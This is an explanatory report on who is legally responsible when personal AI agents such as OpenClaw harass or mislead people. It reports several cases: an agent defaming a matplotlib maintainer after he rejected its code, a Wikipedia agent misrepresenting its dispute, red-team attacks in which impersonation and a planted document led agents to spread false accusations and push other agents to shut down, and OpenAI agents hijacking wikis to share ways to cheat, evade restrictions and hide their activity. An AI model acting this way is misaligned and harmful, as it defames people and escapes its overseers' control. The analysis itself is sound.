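# Who answers when a personal AI agent harasses or misleads people in public forums

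## What is a personal AI agent, and who stands behind what it posts?

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and act online for an individual, using its own accounts or that person's. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers when someone types to it, a personal agent has tools (a web browser, a command line, a way to send messages), keeps notes between sessions and runs on a schedule. It can reply to a forum thread while the person who set it up is asleep.

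Most of what follows uses OpenClaw as its example. OpenClaw is free software that the non-profit OpenClaw Foundation develops in the open. It began as a hobby project, came out in November 2025 and spread very quickly, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists only a few prerequisites for running it: an access key from a model company, a machine that stays on (an old desktop will do), a WhatsApp account, some free software and a bit of comfort with the command line.

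People mostly use these agents for dull work such as sorting email, watching a calendar and fixing bugs. Some agents also post in public, and a few have attacked people there. In February 2026, one published a long denunciation of a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Quite possibly no human chose the words of such a post or read them before they went up, which puts anyone who wants to complain about it in an odd position.

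Several people and organisations nonetheless contributed to it. The deployer is the individual who configures an agent and starts it. The model provider is the company or group that trains the language model and supplies it, either as a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. OpenClaw is an agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, memory, schedules and accounts. The host platform is the site or forum where the agent's posts appear, and the target is the person the agent insults, defames or deceives.

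(Other writers cut this up differently. "Deployer" in the EU AI Act leaves out anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, which would exclude many hobbyists. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the individual at the keyboard the "user" and keep "deployer" for a business in the middle that adapts the model.)

### How a post comes about

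Suppose someone sets up an agent to take part in a forum for amateur astronomers.

The agent's character and rules sit in plain-text files in a folder on the deployer's machine. At the start of each session, the framework copies them into the prompt, the text the model receives. OpenClaw uses one file for operating instructions (AGENTS.md), one for facts about the deployer (USER.md) and one for "persona, boundaries, tone" (SOUL.md). The default persona file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, includes the line "Have opinions" and ends by inviting the model to rewrite the file as it goes, provided it tells the user. In its advice on writing a persona, OpenClaw lists "maintain professionalism at all times" among the bad rules, but it also warns on the same page that the tone of public replies must suit the setting.

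Memory works in the same way. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent keeps dated daily notes and a longer-lived file of facts and decisions, which it draws on in later sessions. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes this arrangement as a scaffold that gives a model a lasting identity "without hard-coding any of it". The personality that the astronomers meet therefore comes partly from the model's training and partly from a page of English that the deployer or the agent can change in a minute.

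A run can be started by a message from the deployer, a notification that somebody has mentioned the agent, or a clock. Under *Heartbeat migration*, OpenClaw's current guide to scheduling, a first setup normally creates a job that runs every 30 minutes, which the deployer can edit, disable or delete. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes an earlier design in which the agent read a checklist file at the same interval. Other frameworks have this feature too, including Hermes, as Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes. OpenClaw's default check reports privately to the deployer. An agent that searches a forum for threads to answer does so because the deployer added a job for that or told the agent to add one.

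The framework then combines the persona file, the rules, the relevant memory and the new forum comment, and sends them to a model, usually over the internet to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model returns text, which may include a structured request to use a tool, such as "post the following reply in this thread". The model cannot post anything by itself. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes that however inappropriate the model's answer is, the software around the model accepts the answer and acts on it, or doesn't.

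In practice, the wrapper mostly carries out what the model requests. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains that the wrapper validates a tool request against a schema before executing it. This checks the request's form, such as whether it includes a thread number and whether the reply is text, but not whether the reply is true or cruel. The wrapper then carries out the request with the account's login, and the astronomers see a new post.

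The framework returns the result to the model, which may generate another action request, and this repeats until the model generates none. The framework saves a transcript. The agent may also save a note, for instance that a certain moderator deleted its post, and a later session can load that note with its other input. A hostile remark about a named person can therefore carry over from one day to the next in a file the deployer has never opened.

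Whatever the agent reads also enters its prompt, so strangers can steer it by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a forum comment. This is called prompt injection. IMDA warns that these instructions can stay in the agent's memory and take effect much later. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." This complicates blame, because the person who wanted the attack may be neither the deployer nor anyone the deployer knows.

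### Where a human could approve the post

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. An older version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* listed emails, tweets, public posts and "anything that leaves the machine" under the heading "Ask first". The current *AGENTS.md template* is looser, letting the agent freely send messages and posts that the user asked for. The agent should ask first only about "public or outbound actions the user did not request."

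That rule sounds sensible for a request like "tell the forum I can't make Saturday", but it limits the agent much less under a standing order. If the deployer once wrote "take part in the forum and answer people who reply to you", every later post is arguably something the user asked for, including one that calls a moderator a fraud. In either version, the rule is also only text in the prompt, which the model may not follow. IMDA's case study calls prompt-level approval rules "not fail-safe" and recommends controls in the system itself for anything high-stakes or irreversible.

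OpenClaw has such controls. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a setting for shell commands that runs from "deny" through "ask" to "full". With "ask", the framework holds any command that is not on a pre-approved list until a person approves it. Commands on the deployer's own machine run without asking by default, which OpenClaw's trust model justifies as "intentional UX", meaning deliberate convenience. The setting also fits the problem poorly because it governs commands, not posts as such. An agent can publish through a browser or a messaging tool instead, and a person who approves a command may see a file name but not the insult inside the file. The hook that lets a plugin cancel an outgoing message fits better, but the deployer has to install or write the plugin.

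Deployers probably don't usually supervise what their agents post. This is a judgement based on the defaults and some individual accounts, without a survey, but it is fairly safe because much of what people want from these agents is the ability to work unattended. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, described people who start an agent and come back in a week to see what it has done. The deployer in that case recalled answering the agent's reports of new comments with "you respond, dont ask me", according to a statement that The Shamblog later printed.

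Communities where agents post can ask for the opposite. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, offers its projects a set of rules for visiting agents that let an agent draft a text but require a person to send it. These rules too are instructions that a model reads, and nothing enforces them on the deployer's machine.

### What each party can see, change and stop

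| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and answers that pass through its own service; nothing if the deployer runs downloaded weights | The model's training; its usage policy (the contractual rules for customers) | A single answer, or a customer's access to the service |
| Framework maker | Normally nothing of a particular run | Default files and permissions; later versions | Nothing on a machine that already has the software |
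| Deployer | The persona file, memory, transcripts and posts | The persona, tools, schedule, approval settings and choice of model | The agent, at any time, and usually its posts |
| Host platform | The post, the account, and sign-up and connection data | Its own rules and labels | The post and the account |
| Target | The post | Nothing | Nothing directly; can reply, report or sue |

Each request to a provider includes the agent's persona file and memory, so the provider may hold better evidence of how an attack came about than the site that displays it. But the provider handles an enormous amount of traffic from other customers, may never learn where the text ended up, and sees only the requests sent to it. The matplotlib deployer reported switching between several providers, so that none could see everything the agent was doing.

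Shambaugh complained that no central actor, including the framework maker, can shut these agents down, because the free software is already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The maker can release a safer default, but users would have to choose to install it.

Reed and colleagues argue that putting the full burden on any one party in a supply chain like this would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. In their account, developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know the purpose but not the failure modes. Burgess, whose theory is based on which component in a chain was free to refuse, also expects blame to spread in complicated cases but leaves the agent's owner with "ultimate responsibility".

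For personal agents, the table somewhat supports Burgess. Reed and colleagues have in mind banks and online platforms, which buy finished systems whose inner workings the supplier may keep confidential. A hobbyist running OpenClaw has the persona file and the transcripts on one machine, and can turn the agent off there. This hobbyist may be excused for not knowing the model's weaknesses, but if they don't know what the agent posted, it is mostly because they haven't looked.

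### The kinds of wrong

People call nearly all of this "harassment", which runs together acts that the law treats very differently.

- An insult is abuse or ridicule that asserts no checkable fact. It is usually lawful in the United States and, short of gross offensiveness, in England; in Germany it can be a crime.
- Repeated harassment is a course of conduct that alarms or distresses a particular person. It is unlawful in England, where it takes conduct on at least two occasions, and American federal and state laws forbid the more serious forms.
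- A threat announces harm to come. Threats of violence are generally crimes in the United States, England and EU countries, and demanding something in return for keeping a secret can be blackmail.
- Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to someone other than the target, that damages the target's reputation. It is unlawful in the United States, England and EU countries, though true statements and honest opinions usually escape.
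- Deception about facts is plain lying to readers. It is usually lawful in the United States and England unless the lie also defrauds or defames someone or, in England, is a knowing falsehood meant to cause real harm.
- Deception about being human is letting readers believe that a person wrote the post. It is usually lawful in the United States, except where a bot-labelling law such as California's requires disclosure.

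One post can be several of these at once. In "The moderator is a pathetic little tyrant who takes bribes from telescope shops," the phrase "pathetic little tyrant" is an insult, and the accusation of bribery is defamation if it is false.

### Some legal vocabulary

Most claims a target might bring are torts. In American and English law, a tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for money or for an order to stop. (EU countries have their own equivalents.) Negligence is the tort of causing harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would, when the law imposed a duty to take care. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, and EU law applies it to makers of defective products. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. In England and the United States, the standard case is an employer's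 liability for wrongs an employee commits on the job. Intermediary immunity protects a host from liability for what its users post, either fully or on conditions. Its main sources are section 230 in the United States and the Digital Services Act in the EU.

The word "agent" causes trouble because it means different things in computing and in law. In computing, it means a program that picks its own steps towards a goal. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human keeps, from solution autonomy, which the human hands to the software. In American and English law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control, and that can bind the principal by its actions. Agency law sets the rules for when those actions bind the principal.

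OpenClaw is an agent only in the computing sense. No American, English or EU law makes such a program a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. Burgess observes that the law treats automated technology as a proxy for human intent, which leaves open whose intent counts and what follows when no one intended the particular post. Reed and colleagues suggest that someone who acts through a human agent or a machine is liable only for foreseeable risks that precautions could have prevented. That roughly describes negligence, but it fits vicarious liability poorly, because a careful employer still pays for a careless employee. Much therefore depends on which comparison a court accepts.

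## What have such agents done to people so far?

The best-documented attack began with a routine pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainer can accept or close. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun sent one to matplotlib on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it.

He explained his reasons later on The Shamblog. Matplotlib wants a person who understands the change behind any new code. This task was also meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself, measured it and written it up, which took him longer than the fix would have, so that a newcomer to the project could learn on it. He thought the effort would be wasted on an AI agent. (The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.)

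The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the closed request. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information about him. In the extracts on The Shamblog, the agent mostly speculates about his motives. It says he felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and writes, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." The agent also accused him of prejudice and, by his account, presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Shambaugh calls the attack defamatory, though a court would have to separate the invented facts from the opinions about his motives.

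He worried more about the software than about his own feelings. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and an agent had just tried to get code into it by damaging the reputation of the person who had rejected that code.

The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression of the threads he happened to read, but it's plausible, since checking the agent's claims took far more work than believing them.

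Then the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards". The site later fired the reporter, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). Two pieces of software had put falsehoods about Shambaugh on the public record within days. He pointed out that angry readers knew whom to blame at Ars Technica and the people in charge responded, whereas nobody had at that point claimed responsibility for MJ Rathbun.

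The agent published an apology, left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, and a reader showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The data, which he released on The Shamblog, show 59 hours of continuous activity from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night and the attack eight hours after the start.

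### What the deployer said

The deployer came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement printed on The Shamblog, they described "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told the agent to create its own scheduled reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects, opening pull requests and replying to comments. They had also told it to blog frequently, because reading a blog was an easier way to follow its progress than getting messages. The agent denounced Shambaugh on that public blog.

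The deployer supervised the agent only through "five to ten word replies", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The deployer's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" appears to be missing. When the agent reported that its comment on the matplotlib thread was getting negative feedback, the deployer told it "you should act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the deployer's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

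The deployer never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. That is harder to excuse than the post itself, because the agent had told the deployer that something had gone wrong, and the deployer could have stopped it at any time. A deployer who doesn't read their agent's blog can at least say that the post came as a surprise. Shambaugh eventually asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account up as a record.

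### A mild persona file

The deployer also released the agent's SOUL.md, which contains no orders to bully people. It describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, keep answers short, make jokes and swear occasionally. Two instructions fit the attack particularly well, "Don't stand down", which warns against letting "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and "Champion Free Speech". But the agent carried out the attack even though the file also called for "charm over cruelty" and the first sentence under the heading "The Only Real Rule" was "Don't be an asshole."

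Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file was. Getting a commercial model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, and the file doesn't contain one. He also wrote that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to produce such a post when asked through their ordinary websites.

It's unclear who wrote the provocative lines. "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like human misspellings. But the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, other lines read like AI prose, and the deployer didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, and may have been influenced by what it read there. Shambaugh's best guess is that the deployer put in several lines and the agent added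 and altered others.

All of this is inferred from the wording of the agent's file, which may seem to explain more than it does once the reader knows what the agent did. A proper test would put an agent with the same file through a few hundred rejected pull requests, using each of the models the deployer had been switching between, and count the denunciations. If a file this mild was enough to produce them, the deployer has a better claim to have been surprised, and many other deployers are running something similar.

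### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations and gave the evidence for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence Shambaugh gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | The attack fell within the 59-hour run. The research and the long posts came too quickly for a person working by hand. The prose has the usual marks of AI writing, while the deployer's statement has spelling errors and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests an absent deployer. |
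| The deployer ordered the attack, or saw it and approved | 20% | The deployer is anonymous, waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology. They could message the agent throughout the run. No logs exist in public beyond the GitHub activity, and the statement and persona file could be inventions. Hype around OpenClaw gave a motive for faking autonomy, and somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency as the story spread. |
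| A human posed as an AI | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and many supposed bots on Moltbook were people. |

The evidence for the first explanation is strong evidence against the third but weak evidence against the second. A 59-hour run with no break for sleep is good evidence that software was doing the posting, but it does little to rule out that a person sent that software one short message in the eighth hour. The speed, the prose style and the apostrophes would all look the same if the deployer had typed "write a blog post about this guy".

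The main evidence on whether the agent acted autonomously or at its deployer's direction is the deployer's word. The agent commented on GitHub that it was told to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but it also claimed in the same exchange to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment. Still, a deployer inventing an excuse could have chosen a more flattering one than "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent acted autonomously looks a bit high, though autonomy still seems more likely than not.

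Others were more sceptical. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said it was impossible to tell from the information online whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that a person could also very easily prompt one to do it.

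The exact scenario matters a good deal for the question of who answers. A deployer who ordered the attack is its author, even if the agent wrote the text, while the conduct of a deployer who merely neglected the agent is harder to classify legally. Shambaugh himself considers the exact scenario unimportant because personalised harassment has become easy either way, which is true for the next target.

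Moltbook is a reason for caution about attributing posts to agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a Reddit-like site that registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. But an early Tsinghua University study, cited by Shambaugh, estimated that 54% of the activity came from humans masquerading as bots. Shambaugh adds that this figure may include people who prompted their agents to post as well as people who typed the posts themselves.

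The number doesn't transfer directly to GitHub. Moltbook had an audience eager to see machines plot and philosophise, so people had good reason to stage such posts. Few people would expect to go viral by sending a small speed improvement to a plotting library. Still, the number means that a post from an agent's account, written in an agent's voice, is weak evidence that no human was involved. Unlike most people on Moltbook, deployers also have an incentive to deny involvement, because "the bot did it on its own" sounds like a defence.

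### A blocked agent on Wikipedia

A similar dispute broke out a few weeks later, and this time the deployer talked to the press. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist was writing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the prose as machine-made, and the agent confirmed that it ran on OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop by triggering a safety feature, and another blocked the account.

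Some days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been, on its talk page, which it could still edit. The agent replied at length and volunteered the full name of its alleged deployer, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against exposing people's identities. An editor tried the stop string again, and this time it failed. The agent then posted a formal complaint about that editor's conduct, alleging that the editor had used a slur ("clanker"), that the stop string was harassment, and that asking who ran the agent was an attack on a private individual.

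Wikipedia also removed the agent's access to the talk page, so the agent moved to a blog and to Moltbook. It called the block fair but portrayed the editors as hostile, and it did not mention the complaint it had filed. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent objecting to being interrogated about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics.

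As in the matplotlib case, the agent responded to a rejection with a blog post airing a grievance. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that the deployer, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The editor whom the agent had accused also searched its code history and found that its operator had changed the code during the argument, between the two uses of the stop string.

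In the closest parallel to the matplotlib case, a human probably nudged the agent toward a grievance that seemed spontaneous. One case is limited evidence, but it makes Shambaugh's second explanation slightly more likely relative to his first.

Some Wikipedia editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a hoax. One called the question academic, because editors would treat a real agent and a person pretending to be one the same way. That approach is sensible for a site deciding whom to block.

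This case did little harm to people, and the agent had at least been open about what it was. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was editing a range of articles from disguised home internet connections and ignoring warnings. It went silent, and Wikipedia blocked it.

### Agents that strangers talked into harm

People other than the deployer can also steer an agent into an attack. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in early 2026 and invited researchers to try to break them. Each agent ran continuously on its own isolated machine, with email and an account on a private server of the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks, some friendly and some hostile.

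The case closest to defamation came just after the two weeks. Natalie Shapira changed her Discord display name to that of the agent Ash's owner and messaged Ash in a new private channel. She said that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm its owner and all Jews, and that Ash should spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, worried recipients were writing to Shapira. No real person seems to have been harmed, since the name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, but Ash would presumably have spread the same accusation about a real person.

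The trick worked because in a new channel, Ash had no history with the account and judged identity by display name and tone. When a researcher had earlier tried the false name in a channel where Ash had already met them, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number didn't match and refused.

Another researcher, Negev Taglicht, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but Taglicht could still edit the document and later added rules. One addition was a table of banned members, with made-up reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira. Another addition invented a "security test day" on which Ash should get other agents to shut down, so Ash sent another agent a manipulative email. Ash also shared the constitution with other agents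 without being asked.

Ash caused one further harm with less prompting. It published an account of its first week on Discord and Moltbook that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and then, as an experiment, rejected every remedy the agent offered and demanded a bigger one. Ash deleted names from its memory, showed the researcher internal records and agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still answered the next message. Its owner ended the episode with a single message telling it to stay. An owner who was paying attention could therefore stop the agent at once, which is evidence against the idea that agents are beyond anyone's control.

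These cases show that such failures can happen. The researchers were looking for individual failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur. The study also records five failed attempts to make agents misbehave. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email however the request was framed. Another would not spread a fake system warning on Moltbook, even when the researcher hid the instructions in code or in an image. The tests also used early-2026 software and models that have since been surpassed.

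The agents in the study hardly ever started anything by themselves. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and kept doing so after a software update fixed some faults in the scheduler. In the matplotlib case, however, MJ Rathbun's deployer had told the agent to schedule its own work and to stop asking. If that account is true, the deployer had configured the agent's independence.

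In the Haman case, the person to blame is clearly whoever impersonated the owner. But on the open internet, the target would see only the agent's message, and the owner's name might be the only one in the agent's records.

### Deception in the Zurich experiment

The clearest case of mass deception lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and none disclosed that a language model had written them.

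Some comments came with a false life story. One account posed as a male survivor of rape, another as a counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the reply was tailored to those guesses.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their models' comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. This result can't show how well the models argued, because a reader who changes their mind about sexual violence after hearing from a survivor is responding partly to the survivor, and in this case the survivor was invented. A delta also records what someone clicked that day, which may differ from what they believe a month later.

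The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. In April 2025 the moderators made the experiment public and filed a complaint with the university. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review of such studies. The researchers decided not to publish.

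This was closer to a supervised operation than to a personal agent, since the researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted. The matplotlib case lacked that human approval, but here it stopped none of the deception because the experiment was designed to deceive. Unlike in the matplotlib case, the moderators could complain to a university that stood behind the accounts and had to reply. If a hobbyist ran the same experiment, there would be no ethics commission to handle a complaint.

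### When the deployer is a company

Large companies also sometimes lose track of the agents they deploy. In September 2026, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. From May onwards, the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

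The agents did not insult or defame anyone, but the wiki's operator, who seems to have been the main victim, spent hours cleaning up. Two outside researchers found the edits while searching the web for stray agents. They traced them to OpenAI through usernames, server logs that pointed to infrastructure OpenAI sometimes uses, and repeated visits from the company's employees. OpenAI had known for weeks but confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

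Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that within days other investigators had found similar messages on more than ten further sites. The likely explanation is that OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post, and they found old sites whose quirks let them leave text anyway. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, said that OpenAI had not been in touch. He held "the people and organizations behind" the software responsible, not the software itself.

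In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). Later that month, Constantin reported findings by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to pressure a real GitHub maintainer (2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

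Companies leave more traces than hobbyists do. Outsiders identified OpenAI even though it kept quiet, while the person behind MJ Rathbun is still anonymous after confessing.

### How thin the record is

On 14 November 2026, J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities, posted a request for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them (Matias, 2026). He expected such cases, both deliberate and accidental, to become more common. He linked to one example, Shambaugh's post from nine months earlier.

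The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it's a poor basis for counting them. The monitor has at least two entries for the takeover of the German wiki, which began in May 2026. Both have summaries marked as AI-generated, and both give the wrong start date. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives spring 2024. Volunteers do much of the detective work and kept finding new sites after the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) notes that OpenAI has conceded its own incident reporting needs to improve.

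The known cases are also unusual. Shambaugh recognised his attacker as software straight away, understood how OpenClaw worked, kept little personal information online and had hours free that day to write a reply. He called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". TomWikiAssist admitted to being an AI almost as soon as anyone raised the matter. If an agent passed for a nasty stranger and targeted someone with no blog or audience, journalists would have no evidence to find.

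A reader's comment under one of Shambaugh's posts on The Shamblog may describe such a case. She wrote that she deleted a social media page after a stalker flooded it with 300 bots, programmed with her personal information to insult her. She said the police weren't equipped to deal with it and the websites didn't care. Nobody appears to have checked her story, and the bots may have been simple scripts without a language model.

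## Does the law treat the deployer as the agent's employer or as the user of a tool?

MJ Rathbun's deployer said that the agent wrote and published its attack on Scott Shambaugh unprompted. If a human assistant had done that, a lawyer would ask whether the assistant was doing their job at the time. If a tool such as a lawnmower had caused harm, the lawyer would ask how carefully its owner had used it. American law currently treats software as a tool. People still compare agents to employees because this agent looked into Shambaugh's past and wrote 1,100 words about it, as a human assistant might.

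### What agency law asks for

American courts usually start from the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose Restatements summarise American case law. Courts often cite the Restatements but are not bound by them. Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act".

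Someone who installs OpenClaw and gives it work has arguably done the principal's half of this. The software can't do the other half. A model may refuse a particular request, but it never agrees to work for anybody. In a comment to section 1.04, the Institute's drafters concluded that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that programs are, "at present", instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, applies the same rule even to a program that serves as a go-between. (The words "at present" leave some room for change, and the drafters chose them twenty years ago.)

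Formally, then, the employment route is closed in the United States. It still matters, because a court can borrow a rule by analogy, and because a deployer who says "it acted on its own" is already borrowing one. Under the Restatement, a principal can be liable for an agent's tort in four main ways:

- Under section 7.04, the principal answers for a wrong that the agent had actual authority to commit, or that the principal later ratified, meaning accepted as their own.
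- Under section 7.05, the principal answers for their own negligence in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent.
- Under section 7.07, an employer answers for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong.
- Under section 7.08, the principal answers for some torts that an agent commits with apparent authority, when outsiders reasonably take the agent to be acting for the principal.

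Actual authority covers more than explicit orders. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. The boss never approved the price, but the assistant had actual authority to choose the courier because the assistant could reasonably believe the boss would approve.

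MJ Rathbun's deployer gave the agent a great deal of discretion with the message "you respond, dont ask me". A human assistant who got that message might reasonably feel free to answer a maintainer sharply. It's much harder to believe that the assistant would feel authorised to research the man's past and publish invented details about him. The persona file gives conflicting guidance, since it includes both "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". It also raises a problem that human employment doesn't, because the agent may have written some of the lines itself and nobody knows which ones the deployer wrote. Authority has to come from something the principal communicated, so if the agent added "Don't stand down", that line can't count as the deployer's instruction.

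Ratification looks more promising, since the deployer left the agent running for six days after the attack. But ratifying an act ordinarily requires knowing the material facts, and the deployer admitted only to knowing that a comment had been badly received. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case that raises a further, technical obstacle. The plaintiff claimed that five other defendants had ratified an unlawful advertising text message sent by a company called AC Referral. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that nobody can ratify the act of someone who neither was their agent nor purported to be. MJ Rathbun presented itself as a contributor in its own right, so on a strict reading the deployer couldn't ratify the attack even after reading and approving of it. A court would probably avoid that result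 by treating the decision to leave the post up as the deployer's own conduct.

Apparent authority won't help a target much when the deployer is anonymous. The target's belief that the agent has authority to act for the deployer must be traceable to something the deployer did, so an agent's claim to be acting for a named person isn't enough by itself. The rule fits an agent that posts through its deployer's own account, under the deployer's name and with the deployer's knowledge.

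### Would the attack count as a frolic?

The employment rule would help a target most, because an employer can be liable even if it was careful. A hobbyist could count as an employer. For this purpose, the American Law Institute treats as an employee any agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work, even if the work is unpaid. A deployer who picks the model, tools, schedule and personality has more control over the agent than most employers have over their employees.

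Under this rule, an employer is liable only for acts within the scope of employment. Nineteenth-century English judges distinguished a detour, such as a delivery driver's stop for lunch, from a "frolic of his own", such as driving the firm's cart to the seaside. The employer pays for accidents on the detour but not on the frolic. Under the current American test, in section 7.07(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an act is outside the scope if it belongs to an "independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. That section merged numerous sections of the 1958 edition, according to *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008).

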